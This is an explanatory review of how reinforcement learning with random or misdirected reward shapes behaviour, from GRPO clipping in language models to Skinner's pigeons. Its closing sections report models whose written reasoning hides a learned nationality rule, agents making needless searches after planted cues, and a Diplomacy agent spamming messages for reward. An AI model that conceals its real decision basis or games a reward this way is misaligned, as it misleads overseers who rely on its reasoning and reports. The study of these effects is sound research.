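Under GRPO, if every rollout in a group receives the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group does not change the model. A task whose grader always fails therefore wastes computation but does not directly teach a superstition. Shao and colleagues confirmed that the model did not change when they set the probability of reward to zero. PPO does not guarantee this, because its baseline is another network's estimate, which can lag behind a sudden run of failures. Until the estimate catches up, those failures add noise to the update.

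### What clipping changes

Clipping can give the drift a direction. Trainers often reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates, and clipping limits how far the policy moves during those updates. For each token, the trainer computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated the rollout. With the common limit of 20%, clipping cancels any further upward push on a token whose ratio has passed 1.2, and any further downward push on one whose ratio has fallen below 0.8.

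When rewards are random, an update is equally likely to push a token's probability up or down. Shao and colleagues derive the average push, which is zero while the ratio of the token's current probability to its earlier one is between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping cancels upward pushes above 1.2 and downward pushes below 0.8, so the remaining pushes move the probability back towards its earlier value.

That pull affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pulls back its chance rises, though it does pull back a fall below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, so clipping pulls back any rise of more than 0.004. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. If they are right, an agent that lists the directory twice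 in most rollouts could come to do so in nearly all of them, even while reward carries no information.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude from their analysis that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. The result depends on how language models distribute probability. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, they found that one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of the positions in its responses at the start of training, and at 92% by step 360. In a network with freshly initialised weights, which spreads probability almost evenly, random reward left entropy roughly constant.

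Their proofs use a simplified policy and an advantage that is not divided by the standard deviation, but they also tested the effect of clipping in a real network. Using true rewards, they copied a model's complete training state after one update and changed only the clipping in the next update. The upper limit alone lowered entropy by about 0.0016, and the lower limit alone raised it by about 0.0005. In separate runs with random rewards and equal limits of 20%, the upper limit had the larger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

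Comparing training methods also shows this bias. In *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards. Performance stayed flat under RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and does not clip, and under REBEL, which fits the policy to differences in reward between pairs of responses. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably. GRPO improved the model with one random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance events, and made it worse with another.

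The next experiment removed language from the problem by using a two-armed bandit, a standard test in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Both options were equally good on average. GRPO tended towards whichever option the policy had initially favoured, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, showed no such tendency. GRPO's behaviour is close to a simple superstitious policy, since the agent comes to favour an option more strongly although the choice makes no difference. The flat results for RLOO and REBEL are weaker evidence that those methods avoid superstition, because they concern accuracy on mathematics problems, and a useless habit could change a lot without affecting accuracy.

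### Language models trained on random reward

Shao and colleagues ran the best-known experiments. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, for 300 steps with each of five rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Rule for rewarding a response | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matches the correct answer | +29.1 |
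| Matches the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| Matches an answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Coin toss | +21.4 |
| Puts its answer in the requested box | +13.8 |

Only the random coin-toss reward is noncontingent, because the rewards for wrong answers and for boxes still depend on the model's output, even though they are misdirected. Changing the probability of the random reward to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% also led to large gains, though at different speeds.

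OLMo and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random reward, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to improve only after about 100 steps. Random reward raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult school competition. The gains from spurious rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 edition, which was written after the model's training data ended.

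Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35% or less for answers without code. Under random reward, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%, although the rewards did not favour code.

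The model's habit of writing code was useful, so it was not a ritual. Making the model begin each response by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, though the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. But the random reward did not depend on whether a habit was useful. A version of OLMo-2-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions wrote code in 98% of its answers. Only 21% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 40% of its answers in plain language. It used code less after training with rewards based on correct answers or majority votes, but not after training with random reward. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring how noncontingent reward affects a harmful habit.

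### Disputed explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent gains to clipping. They disabled it in three ways, and accuracy no longer rose on average. Two of the methods made only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect, but they also made only an eighth as many updates. The third removed clipping from the code and kept the number of updates the same. Its results varied widely between seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

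Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite with the same model, similar settings and different training software. Their runs without clipping often improved, while those with clipping could decline. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction is too small to explain the gains.

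That calculation is not decisive, because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random reward, the unclipped part points in a different direction each time, so it accumulates with the square root of the number of updates. A correction one-seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would catch up after about 300 updates. The conflicting experiments are a stronger reason for doubt. Results vary so much between seeds, as Oertell and colleagues also found, that both teams may have run too few seeds to isolate the effect of clipping on accuracy. The evidence that clipping lowers entropy is firmer, because Park and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both measured it. But lower entropy is not enough to improve a model, since entropy also fell in Llama and OLMo models that gained little or nothing from random reward.

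Data contamination is another possible explanation. If a model saw the test problems and answers before reinforcement learning, training might make it better at recalling them. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the beginnings of test problems to see whether they could complete both the problem and its answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of having memorised MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not. In a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards, the researchers traced recall mainly to layers 18 to 20. Restoring the original weights in part of those layers lowered accuracy on apparently memorised MATH-500 problems from 98% to 86%, but had no effect on LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaked problems.

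This is good evidence that recall contributes to the gains, though some of it comes from models trained to match wrong answers and may not apply to random reward. Recall also does not explain all of the gains. In a more selective test, Yan, Li and colleagues suppressed the relevant neurons only when a problem appeared to trigger recall. The model still solved 109 of the 128 MATH-500 problems it had learned to solve during training. The other 19 are a lower limit on how many relied on recall, because the test may have missed some recalled answers. Performance on LiveMathBench also improved slightly, and it improved on the same problems whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. Yan, Li and colleagues suggest that training had improved the format of the answers or drawn out abilities the model already had.

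Chen and colleagues offer a further explanation, which depends on how capable the model already is. Suppose that $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct. Before division by the standard deviation, a perfect grader would give the correct rollouts a total credit of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, while random reward gives them zero on average. With 16 rollouts, the average credit lost under random reward is 4 if eight are correct and 3 if twelve are. Strong models therefore lose less, and their training should also fluctuate less. Chen and colleagues saw smoother training in models that started near 70% accuracy than in models that started near 50%.

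The formula explains why strong models might suffer less from random reward, but not why they improve. It is also symmetrical, so a group with four correct rollouts loses as little as one with twelve. As evidence against contamination, Chen and colleagues report that R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random reward without clipping, then collapsed at around step 150. But they also report signs of contamination in both its base model and the stronger model, so the result cannot rule out recall.

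Mao and colleagues ran a cleaner test by generating new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. They compared versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points before any reinforcement learning. A version from the end of the main training phase, which used mostly web text, gained an average of 4.3 percentage points from random reward. A slightly later version, trained briefly on more selective and task-focused data, gained an average of 26.8 points from a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Most of that gain came from four of its eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Contamination therefore cannot fully explain the gains, and some OLMo models can also gain from random reward despite the family's earlier failures.

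They also tested whether the difference came from the responses each version generated. They saved one set of responses with random rewards attached and trained both versions on it. They repeated this 16 times and also used responses from the other version.

| Source of the saved responses | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
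| Later version | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

Within each row, both versions received the same text and the same rewards, so chance had favoured the same responses for both, yet the later version changed more. The number of correct responses in the batch, which is central to Chen and colleagues' account, cannot explain that difference. How a model changes in response to the same noise depends on something about its existing weights, but Mao and colleagues do not establish the exact mechanism.

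Across 12 versions saved during the second phase, the average effect of random reward ranged from a gain of 26.8 points to a loss of 11.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. A developer whose environment mistakenly gives random reward could therefore see accuracy rise, fall or stay flat, so rising accuracy would not show that the rewards were sound.

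## Rituals in animals and people rewarded regardless of what they do

The experiments on random reward in language models mostly measured accuracy, whereas psychologists who rewarded animals and people regardless of what they did recorded the behaviour itself. The psychologists agree that repeated movements appear, but they have disagreed for decades about what causes them.

### Skinner's pigeons

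Skinner kept his pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One made two or three anticlockwise turns between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these movements was noticeable before the regular feedings began.

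Skinner attributed the rituals to accidental reinforcement, the feedback loop between chance pairings and behaviour described earlier. The loop should work best when feedings are close together, and Skinner found one-minute intervals much less effective than 15-second ones. He argued that a pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied as time passes after a meal, so widely spaced feedings are less likely to coincide with the same movement. He added that longer intervals give the bird more time to repeat the movement without reward, which weakens it.

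Skinner took the variety between birds as evidence that the movements were not built in. Pólya's urn, a standard probability model, shows why accidental reinforcement predicts this variety. Suppose each bird has a jar containing one slip marked "turn" and one marked "bob". At every feeding, a slip is drawn at random and put back with another of the same kind. Across many birds, each movement averages 50% of the slips, but the individual jars diverge. In the long run, half of them hold at least three times as many slips of one kind as of the other. Luck in the early draws largely determines which movement becomes more common in each jar.

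However, Skinner mostly described what he saw, as Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*. His only quantitative record came from one bird, whose hopping steps he counted with a mechanical device.

### What the birds did second by second

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure but recorded the pigeons' behaviour much more closely. Four pigeons received free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, over 72 to 137 daily sessions. Simmelhag watched them and pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour.

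All four birds ended up pecking at the wall around the hopper shortly before food arrived. On the 12-second schedule, the pecking began 6 to 8 seconds after a feeding and usually continued until the next one. Earlier in the interval, the birds turned in quarter circles, flapped their wings, pecked at the floor or moved along the wall. These early activities varied more from bird to bird. They rarely coincided with food, so accidental reinforcement does not easily explain them.

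How the pecking developed is even harder to reconcile with Skinner's account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the hopper opening than on anything else, and food arrived more often during this behaviour than during any other. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened it, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, although it had not pecked in any earlier session.

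The birds also pecked more when food was more likely. The irregular schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds long, and two birds pecked slightly less between about 12 and 17 seconds after a feeding. Making food depend on pecking a key changed the overall pattern very little.

Staddon and Simmelhag thought that stimulus substitution explained most of the pecking. On this account, the time since the last meal becomes a signal for food, like the bell in Pavlov's experiments with dogs, and produces the same response as food itself, which in pigeons is pecking. They cite an experiment by Williams and Williams in which pigeons pecked a lighted key that signalled food, even though each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. Because the pigeons kept pecking despite losing food, accidental rewards are not needed to explain why pecking persists. But stimulus substitution did not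 seem to cover every case, partly because other laboratories had seen birds keep up other movements for long periods.

### A feeding pattern in the wrong place

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments and did not find the variety of behavior Skinner reported. Most of their birds did not peck at the wall either. The four pigeons in the first experiment behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper. They then returned to its wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, scratched at the wall and bumped it with their breasts. These movements emerged within the first two daily sessions.

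The next four experiments, with four birds in each, tested whether accidental rewards were responsible.

| Change to the procedure | Prediction if accidental rewards cause the movements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train two birds to peck and two to turn, then give free food | The trained movement continues | Pecking and turning declined rapidly, and the usual movements at the wall took over |
| Stop the food for 12 sessions, then resume it | Different movements appear | The usual movements returned |
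| Give food when a bird stays near the hopper | Movements at the wall increase sharply | No consistent increase |
| Withhold food if a bird is near the hopper | Movements at the wall do not become established | All four birds developed them at first, but they later declined in three |

The second result conflicts with an observation Skinner had offered as support. He twice stopped feeding one bird until its hopping died out. When he resumed the food, the hopping returned the first time, but the second time the bird began walking around the cage instead. Skinner saw this in only one bird, whereas all four of Timberlake and Lucas's birds went back to the same pattern. The last result shows that consequences still matter, since a real penalty eventually reduced the movements in most birds. But the birds replaced them with circling or standing to one side, which other birds had already done under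 free food.

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding triggers parts of the pigeon's natural food-seeking behaviour. Wild pigeons eat scattered seeds, so after finding one it makes sense to search nearby. In the chamber, the same search is useless because food always reappears in one place. To test this idea, Timberlake and Lucas moved the hopper to the middle of the floor. Two of four birds then mainly walked around the centre with their heads towards the floor, as if foraging, but the other two still directed many movements at a wall. The purpose of the wall movements is less clear, though they resemble the way young pigeons beg for food.

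Comparing species supports the feeding explanation. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe experiments in which ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved much like pigeons when food arrived regardless of their actions. Chickens on the same schedules almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor, which is how their wild counterparts forage. Accidental reinforcement alone would not predict that rituals depend so strongly on the species.

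Skinner maintained his view in *Upon Further Reflection*, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation. He wrote that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that the resulting ritual was "of unpredictable topography", meaning that its form could not be predicted. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, also questions whether the later studies replicated Skinner's, because they concentrated on behaviour that had already settled down. Staddon and Simmelhag's results give this objection some support. In their first three sessions, the birds' sequences of behaviour varied much more than in later ones, and three of the four birds had no single activity that regularly came just before food.

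Timberlake and Lucas suggest that Skinner saw varied rituals partly because he looked for any movement that became more frequent. Circling just after a meal and head-bobbing just before the next one would count as two different rituals, although most of Timberlake and Lucas's birds did both. Some of their birds scratched more, while others swung their necks more. The shared pattern is well established, but chance rewards could still have influenced these smaller differences.

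### Experiments with people

The evidence for lasting rituals in adults is weak. In 1987, Koichi Ono gave 20 university students three levers while a timer delivered rewards at fixed or varying intervals of 30 or 60 seconds. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, only three of the students developed consistent superstitious behaviour.

Children may be more susceptible than adults. *Acquisition of Superstitious Behavior with Children* (Wagner and Morris, 1980), an early report of work published in 1987, describes a mechanical clown that dispensed marbles to 12 preschool children, who could trade them for toys. Six children received a marble every 15 seconds and the other six every 30 seconds, whatever they did. Between a third and a half of the children developed apparent superstitions, such as touching the clown or making faces. Four others had dominant behaviours that were hard to classify,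 and three did very little of anything in particular. The interval made no difference. Superstitions were more common than among Ono's students, but the two experiments used different tasks and criteria, so the gap may not reflect age.

Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024), in *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, gave people far more possible actions. In a 100-round game, 281 participants tried to find gems by entering sequences of four keys, in any combination. The computer decided each outcome at random, with an average success rate of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the group. About half (141) also predicted their chance of success in each round and rated their control over the results every ten rounds.

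Participants' feeling of control rose with the success rate up to about 50%, then levelled off. They were also more likely to repeat a sequence after a win than after a loss. The difference was more than 15 percentage points in every group except the 90% group, where it was 4 points and not statistically significant. People who showed a larger difference tended to report more control at the end. This difference directly measures the first step in Skinner's account, in which an accidental success makes an action more likely.

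Groups with higher success rates also tried a narrower range of sequences. A player who keeps entering one sequence and wins 90% of the time has little opportunity to learn that any other sequence would work as well. Making predictions and ratings during the game seems to have helped a little, since participants who did so estimated the success rate more accurately and reported less control afterwards. However, players lost nothing by repeating a sequence, and the study did not test whether their preferences would last.

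Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe two other experiments on how such mistakes persist. In one, by Catania and Cutts, pressing one button sometimes earned a reward, while pressing another never did. Most participants pressed both. They stopped pressing the useless button once the experimenters imposed a delay after each switch between buttons, so that a reward could no longer closely follow a useless press. This fits accidental reinforcement, although Ingvarsson and Fernandez caution that the delay could have affected behaviour in other ways.

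In the other experiment, by Aeschleman and colleagues, some participants tried to keep the word "good" on a computer screen and others tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing, but a timer controlled both words. Those who saw "bad" only every six minutes, or never, were the most confident that they had found a method that worked, since almost any precaution appears to succeed when the bad outcome is rare.

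Human experiments are also hard to interpret because people invent explanations. Someone who presses a lever three times before each reward may be acting on a mistaken theory rather than on a habit that reward has strengthened. Ingvarsson and Fernandez therefore doubt that the human studies provide convincing evidence of accidental reinforcement. People can also copy rituals from each other. In *Behavior and illusions*, superstitious behaviour was short-lived or declined in participants who faced the task alone, but it persisted when newcomers could learn from earlier participants, the first of whom was working with the experimenters.

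### Monkeys that found an order in random rewards

In the human experiments, reward seemed to influence which actions people repeated. *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement* (Jin, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) reports preferences in monkeys that do not depend on reward in this way. Three macaques saw two pictures at a time and touched one. Both pictures came from one of two sets of five. The first set had a hidden ranking, and touching the higher-ranked picture always earned a reward. The second set had no ranking, and reward did not depend on the choice. Its average reward rate was about 75%, nearly the same as for the ranked set. Trials with the two sets came in an unpredictable order, and each session used new pictures.

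The monkeys learned the real ranking, but they also treated the unranked pictures as if they were ranked too. They consistently preferred some of these pictures to others, and the order they appeared to follow during training predicted their choices when they later saw new pairs.

Jin and colleagues then made favouritism costly. A picture in the unranked set now paid off more often if the monkey had been passing it over. After the monkey had declined a picture $n$ times in a row, its chance of reward was

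$$1-(1-0.3)^{n+1}$$

A picture that the monkey had chosen at its last appearance therefore had a 30% chance of giving a reward. Declining the picture once raised this chance to 51%, and declining it twice to about 66%. The best policy was to choose all the pictures about equally often. The monkeys' preferences weakened but did not disappear.

To see whether simple learning from reward could explain this, Jin and colleagues simulated the task with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm keeps an estimate $Q$ of how much reward each choice brings. After receiving a reward $r$, it moves the estimate for that choice a fraction $\delta$ of the way towards the result:

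$$Q \leftarrow Q + \delta\,(r - Q)$$

The simulated learner chooses with some randomness but usually picks the option with the higher estimate, so lucky early rewards can create a preference, as in Skinner's account. The table shows how strongly choices among the unranked pictures followed a consistent order. Random choices do not score exactly zero, because sorting any five noisy scores produces some apparent ranking.

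| Learner | Reward independent of choice | Favouritism penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Q-learning | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Random choices | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Q-learning matched the monkeys' behaviour when reward was independent of their choices, but it produced no reliable preferences once favouring some pictures was penalised. When choosing among the unranked pictures, the monkeys were as likely to repeat a choice after a failure as after a success, so they showed no sign of responding to individual rewards. Accidental reinforcement is therefore a poor explanation for their behaviour, even when reward was independent of choice and a simulation of it fits the overall result.

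Jin and colleagues suggest that the monkeys carried over an expectation from the ranked trials. All three had also practised ranking tasks before, two of them for years. The monkeys may instead have simply liked some pictures more than others. The Q-learning model in the comparison had no term for such preferences, or for a habit of repeating earlier choices, so its failure does not establish that the monkeys inferred an abstract order. The monkeys' behaviour does show that a learner can bring a preference to a task and keep it when reward does not support it, or even counts against it.

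### When a false connection is worth the cost

In a 1977 study described by Inside Science, the psychologist Peter Killeen found that pigeons could tell outcomes they had caused from random ones about as well as people could. If animals can make such judgements, it is puzzling that evolution has left them prone to superstition.

The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko proposed an answer in 2009. They compared superstition to a good wager, using the example of a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass. The rustle might be a cat. Suppose that the probability of a cat is $p$, that fleeing costs the mouse $c$ in lost feeding time, and that fleeing from a real cat saves it $b$. Fleeing pays on average whenever

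$$p\,b > c$$

If escaping a cat benefits a mouse 100 times as much as running away harms it, the mouse should flee whenever the probability that a cat is present exceeds 1%. At a probability of 2%, 98 of every 100 escapes are false alarms, but the mouse still does better by fleeing every time. False alarms are most common when the probability is low but still above the threshold. Fleeing is usually right if the signal is strongly associated with a cat. If the association is very weak, fleeing does more harm than good, and selection should remove the response.

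This explains frequent mistakes about connections that are sometimes real. Foster and Kokko extended the argument to connections that are never real by supposing that an animal cannot tell all causes apart. Suppose rustling grass means a cat 4% of the time, rustling leaves overhead never mean one, and a mouse hears both equally often but cannot tell them apart. The average probability is then 2%, so the mouse does best to flee from both sounds. Fleeing from the leaves never helps, but the mouse cannot stop doing it without also ignoring the grass.

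The argument shows that a tendency to form false associations can be useful, but not that any particular ritual is. An animal gains little by avoiding a harmless movement if doing so makes it more likely to miss a meal. The same tendency would do more harm than good if the ritual were harmful enough or the missed opportunity small enough.

### Two sources of a ritual

A ritual under noncontingent reward could therefore come from accidental reinforcement or from amplification of something the learner already tended to do. Accidental reinforcement should produce different rituals in similar individuals, because chance decides which action the reward follows, whereas amplification should produce similar rituals in them. The pigeon experiments mostly favour amplification, because the birds converged on a few feeding movements even when their early rewards had coincided with something else. The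 key-press study better supports accidental reinforcement, at least over short periods, because a chance win made people more likely to repeat what they had just done.

The two processes can also work together when existing tendencies determine which actions are common enough to coincide with reward and chance selects among them. GRPO's bias towards outputs that are already likely under the model resembles the amplification seen in pigeons, although the mechanisms differ.

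## Useless steps and phrases in trained language models

Researchers have documented several useless steps and phrases in trained language models, often with good evidence that training produced them. None of the cases closely matches Skinner's experiment, because at least part of the reward depended on what the models did. In some cases, a useless step accompanied success that the model had earned by other means. In others, a fault or a poorly designed reward reinforced the step itself, so the reward was misdirected rather than noncontingent.

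*Superstition in the Network*, a 2019 paper by Bontrager and colleagues, was an early use of the word "superstition" for neural networks. They trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on four video games designed so that the obvious rewards lead away from the best result, and several of the games reliably misled it. Reward in those games still depended on the agent's moves, so the paper is about agents that settle for a poor strategy rather than agents that learn a ritual.

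### Reasoning that accompanied reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but trainers often check only the answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such training rewards a correct answer whether or not the answer depends on the written reasoning. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) argues that useless passages can survive training because each update reinforces everything in a successful rollout. It compares these passages to vestigial organs, which remain in the body after losing their function.

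The main evidence comes from a loan-approval experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues in *Do models say what they learn?*. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to approve or reject applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. In the main run, they rewarded the model for approving any Canadian and rejecting any American. The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps, and 99.5% of its recommendations on 2,000 new applications followed it.

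The written reasoning never gave nationality as a reason. It discussed factors such as income, expenses and employment, and its tone changed to suit the recommendation. One applicant's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model wrote that this was a minor concern when the application described him as Canadian, but that the risk of default was relatively high when only his nationality was changed to American.

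Arditi ran a further test for the essay to find out whether the model needed this text, forcing the trained model to give its recommendation immediately. Agreement with the rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% if the prompt also stopped asking for reasoning. The essay concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But the drop is too large to dismiss, because guessing would score about 50%, so the model lost between 37% and 52% of its advantage over guessing when it couldn't reason first.

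Another test suggests that the model relied heavily on its written reasoning. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality. They switched the nationality in the application, left the reasoning unchanged and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, although the rule now required the opposite. In a follow-up posted in the discussion of the experiment, the model could add to the reasoning before answering, and 75% of the recommendations stayed the same.

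These results are compatible if the model learned two ways to reach the same answer. It can often apply the nationality rule directly when the reasoning text is absent, but when the text is present, it mostly follows the conclusion that the text already supports. The rule is so simple that the reasoning may be unnecessary in principle, but the trained model still uses it, so the loan reasoning is not a clear example of a ritual. A fairer test would be to train a second model without any reasoning and see whether it learns the rule equally well.

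Up to 0.5 of a possible 3 points depended on putting the reasoning and the recommendation in the requested format, so a response with no reasoning section would presumably have scored lower. The section's content did not affect those points. It is therefore unsurprising that the model kept writing the section, and only its content could be vestigial.

The experiment is better evidence of how such content develops. Arditi and colleagues repeated the training with other rules, based on attributes such as gender, education or income. Before each run, they measured whether responses whose reasoning used the attribute were more likely to be correct. Training tended to make that reasoning more common when those responses were more likely to be correct, and rarer when they were less likely to be.

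If the rule is to approve applicants whose income exceeds their expenses, an untrained model that discusses income will usually reach the right answer. If the rule is reversed, the same discussion leads to the wrong answer, so training favours responses that ignore income or play it down. The measured changes were modest, and another language model judged which responses used the attribute.

Such a habit starts with a real contingency, because early in training, discussing income changes the chance of a correct answer. If the model later learns to apply the rule whatever it writes, the contingency disappears, but GRPO puts little pressure on it to drop the habit. At 99.5% accuracy, all eight rollouts in a group are correct about 96% of the time, and the reward for correctness then gives every rollout an advantage of zero. This follows from the mathematics of GRPO, and Arditi and colleagues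 did not test it.

A reader of the essay objected that a length penalty, which deducts a little reward for longer responses, would remove most useless reasoning. The author agreed that it probably would, but warned that it might also encourage a model to hide information in fewer words. In the loan task, the model might eventually write no reasoning at all, leaving nothing to inspect. Neither of them tested the idea.

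The arithmetic of GRPO supports the objection. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, but four contain a useless paragraph that lowers their reward by 0.01. The rewards are 1 and 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Normalisation turns a tiny penalty into a strong training signal, mainly when the model has mastered the task and its rollouts no longer differ in correctness. On harder tasks, a length penalty could also discourage useful checks that only occasionally change the answer.

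Surplus reasoning probably also occurs outside this small experiment. Goodfire's *reasoning theater* used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its final answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best type of probe was 87.98% accurate on average across all positions in the reasoning, so it could often detect the answer early. However, a model may still need the remaining text to confirm or correct an early answer, and the result does not show that reward produced the surplus.

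### Searches prompted by an irrelevant label

The best-controlled experiment on useless actions is *Spurious Tool Use*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from running Python code. In each run, they added a cue to every question of one type. For example, every factual question might begin with a made-up source label, "WEB_INDEX_742". The label has no bearing on whether a question requires a search, but during training it appeared only on questions where searching tended to help.

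After training, Yang and colleagues gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue, and compared how often it searched:

$$\Delta_{\text{search}} = P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem with cue}) - P(\text{search} \mid \text{same problem without cue})$$

The formula resembles the one for contingency, but it measures how a cue affects the agent's action rather than how an action affects reward. Both conditions used the same problems, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. The test problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of simpler arithmetic problems that the agent had not trained on.

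| Cue added to factual questions in training | DeepMath: searches with cue | DeepMath: without | Difference | GSM8K: searches with cue | GSM8K: without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up source label | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 |
| Request to mark the final answer with tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 |
| The word "REFERENCE" | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 |

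Training with cues produced the habit. The difference was at most 0.4 points in the untrained model and 1.8 points after training on the same questions without cues.

The searches did not improve the answers. The agent solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems with the source label and 84.4% without it. The request for answer tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. Needless searches cannot account for all of that 11.8-point drop, because the agent searched on only 9.5% of the problems. The request must also have affected the answers in some other way, unless part of the gap is due to chance.

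The habit formed only for the tool the agent had learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed at about 45–50%. When Yang and colleagues instead added programming cues to the mathematics problems, the agent used Python on factual questions about as often as agents trained without cues.

The meaning of the cue also mattered. Programming cues added to factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence with a tool makes the habit possible, and that a natural association between the cue and the tool strengthens it. If so, better agents could be more prone to this kind of mistake. But the evidence about competence comes from comparing two tools, search and Python, in one small model with one random seed per run, and the tools differ in more than the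 model's competence with them.

The result fits the way training updates work. Searching raised the chance of reward on factual questions, so training made the model more likely to search when a prompt resembled those questions, and containing the cue was one way to resemble them. If using Python did little to raise reward, training would have done little to link Python to any cue.

In further runs, Yang and colleagues varied the percentage of factual questions among those with the request for answer tags. At 80%, the difference on DeepMath was 11.7 points. At 70%, it was zero. In the 70% run, the other 30% of questions with the cue were mathematics problems, so the agent had many chances to learn that searching after the cue was often pointless. Random faults would rarely create an association as strong as the one in the 80% run over hundreds of questions, so the experiment is more informative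 about unbalanced training data than about broken environments.

The reward did depend on the agent's actions, since searching helped with factual questions. But on mathematics problems that contain the cue, the trained agent fits the definition of a superstitious policy. An extra penalty for unnecessary tool calls removed almost all of the effect.

Agents can also search too much without a planted cue. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes agents that send many nearly identical queries, with no gain in accuracy, when training does not reward efficiency. A reward that checks only the answer does not penalize these extra searches, so a model that has learned to search when it helps gets little training pressure to stop when it doesn't.

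### Rewarded habits that spread

A useless behaviour can start in situations where it earns reward and then spread to situations where it earns none. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a large Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. The model received 1 point for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 points for each message it sent during the movement phases. Fifty messages therefore earned as much as one captured centre, not counting a smaller bonus for holding extra territory.

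The agent began sending duplicate messages, an ordinary response to misdirected reward. It also began writing duplicate entries in its diary, a tool for storing notes, although diary entries earned no reward. Both kinds of duplicate became more common late in training, whether the researchers counted them by matching text or by using features from another model's internal activity.

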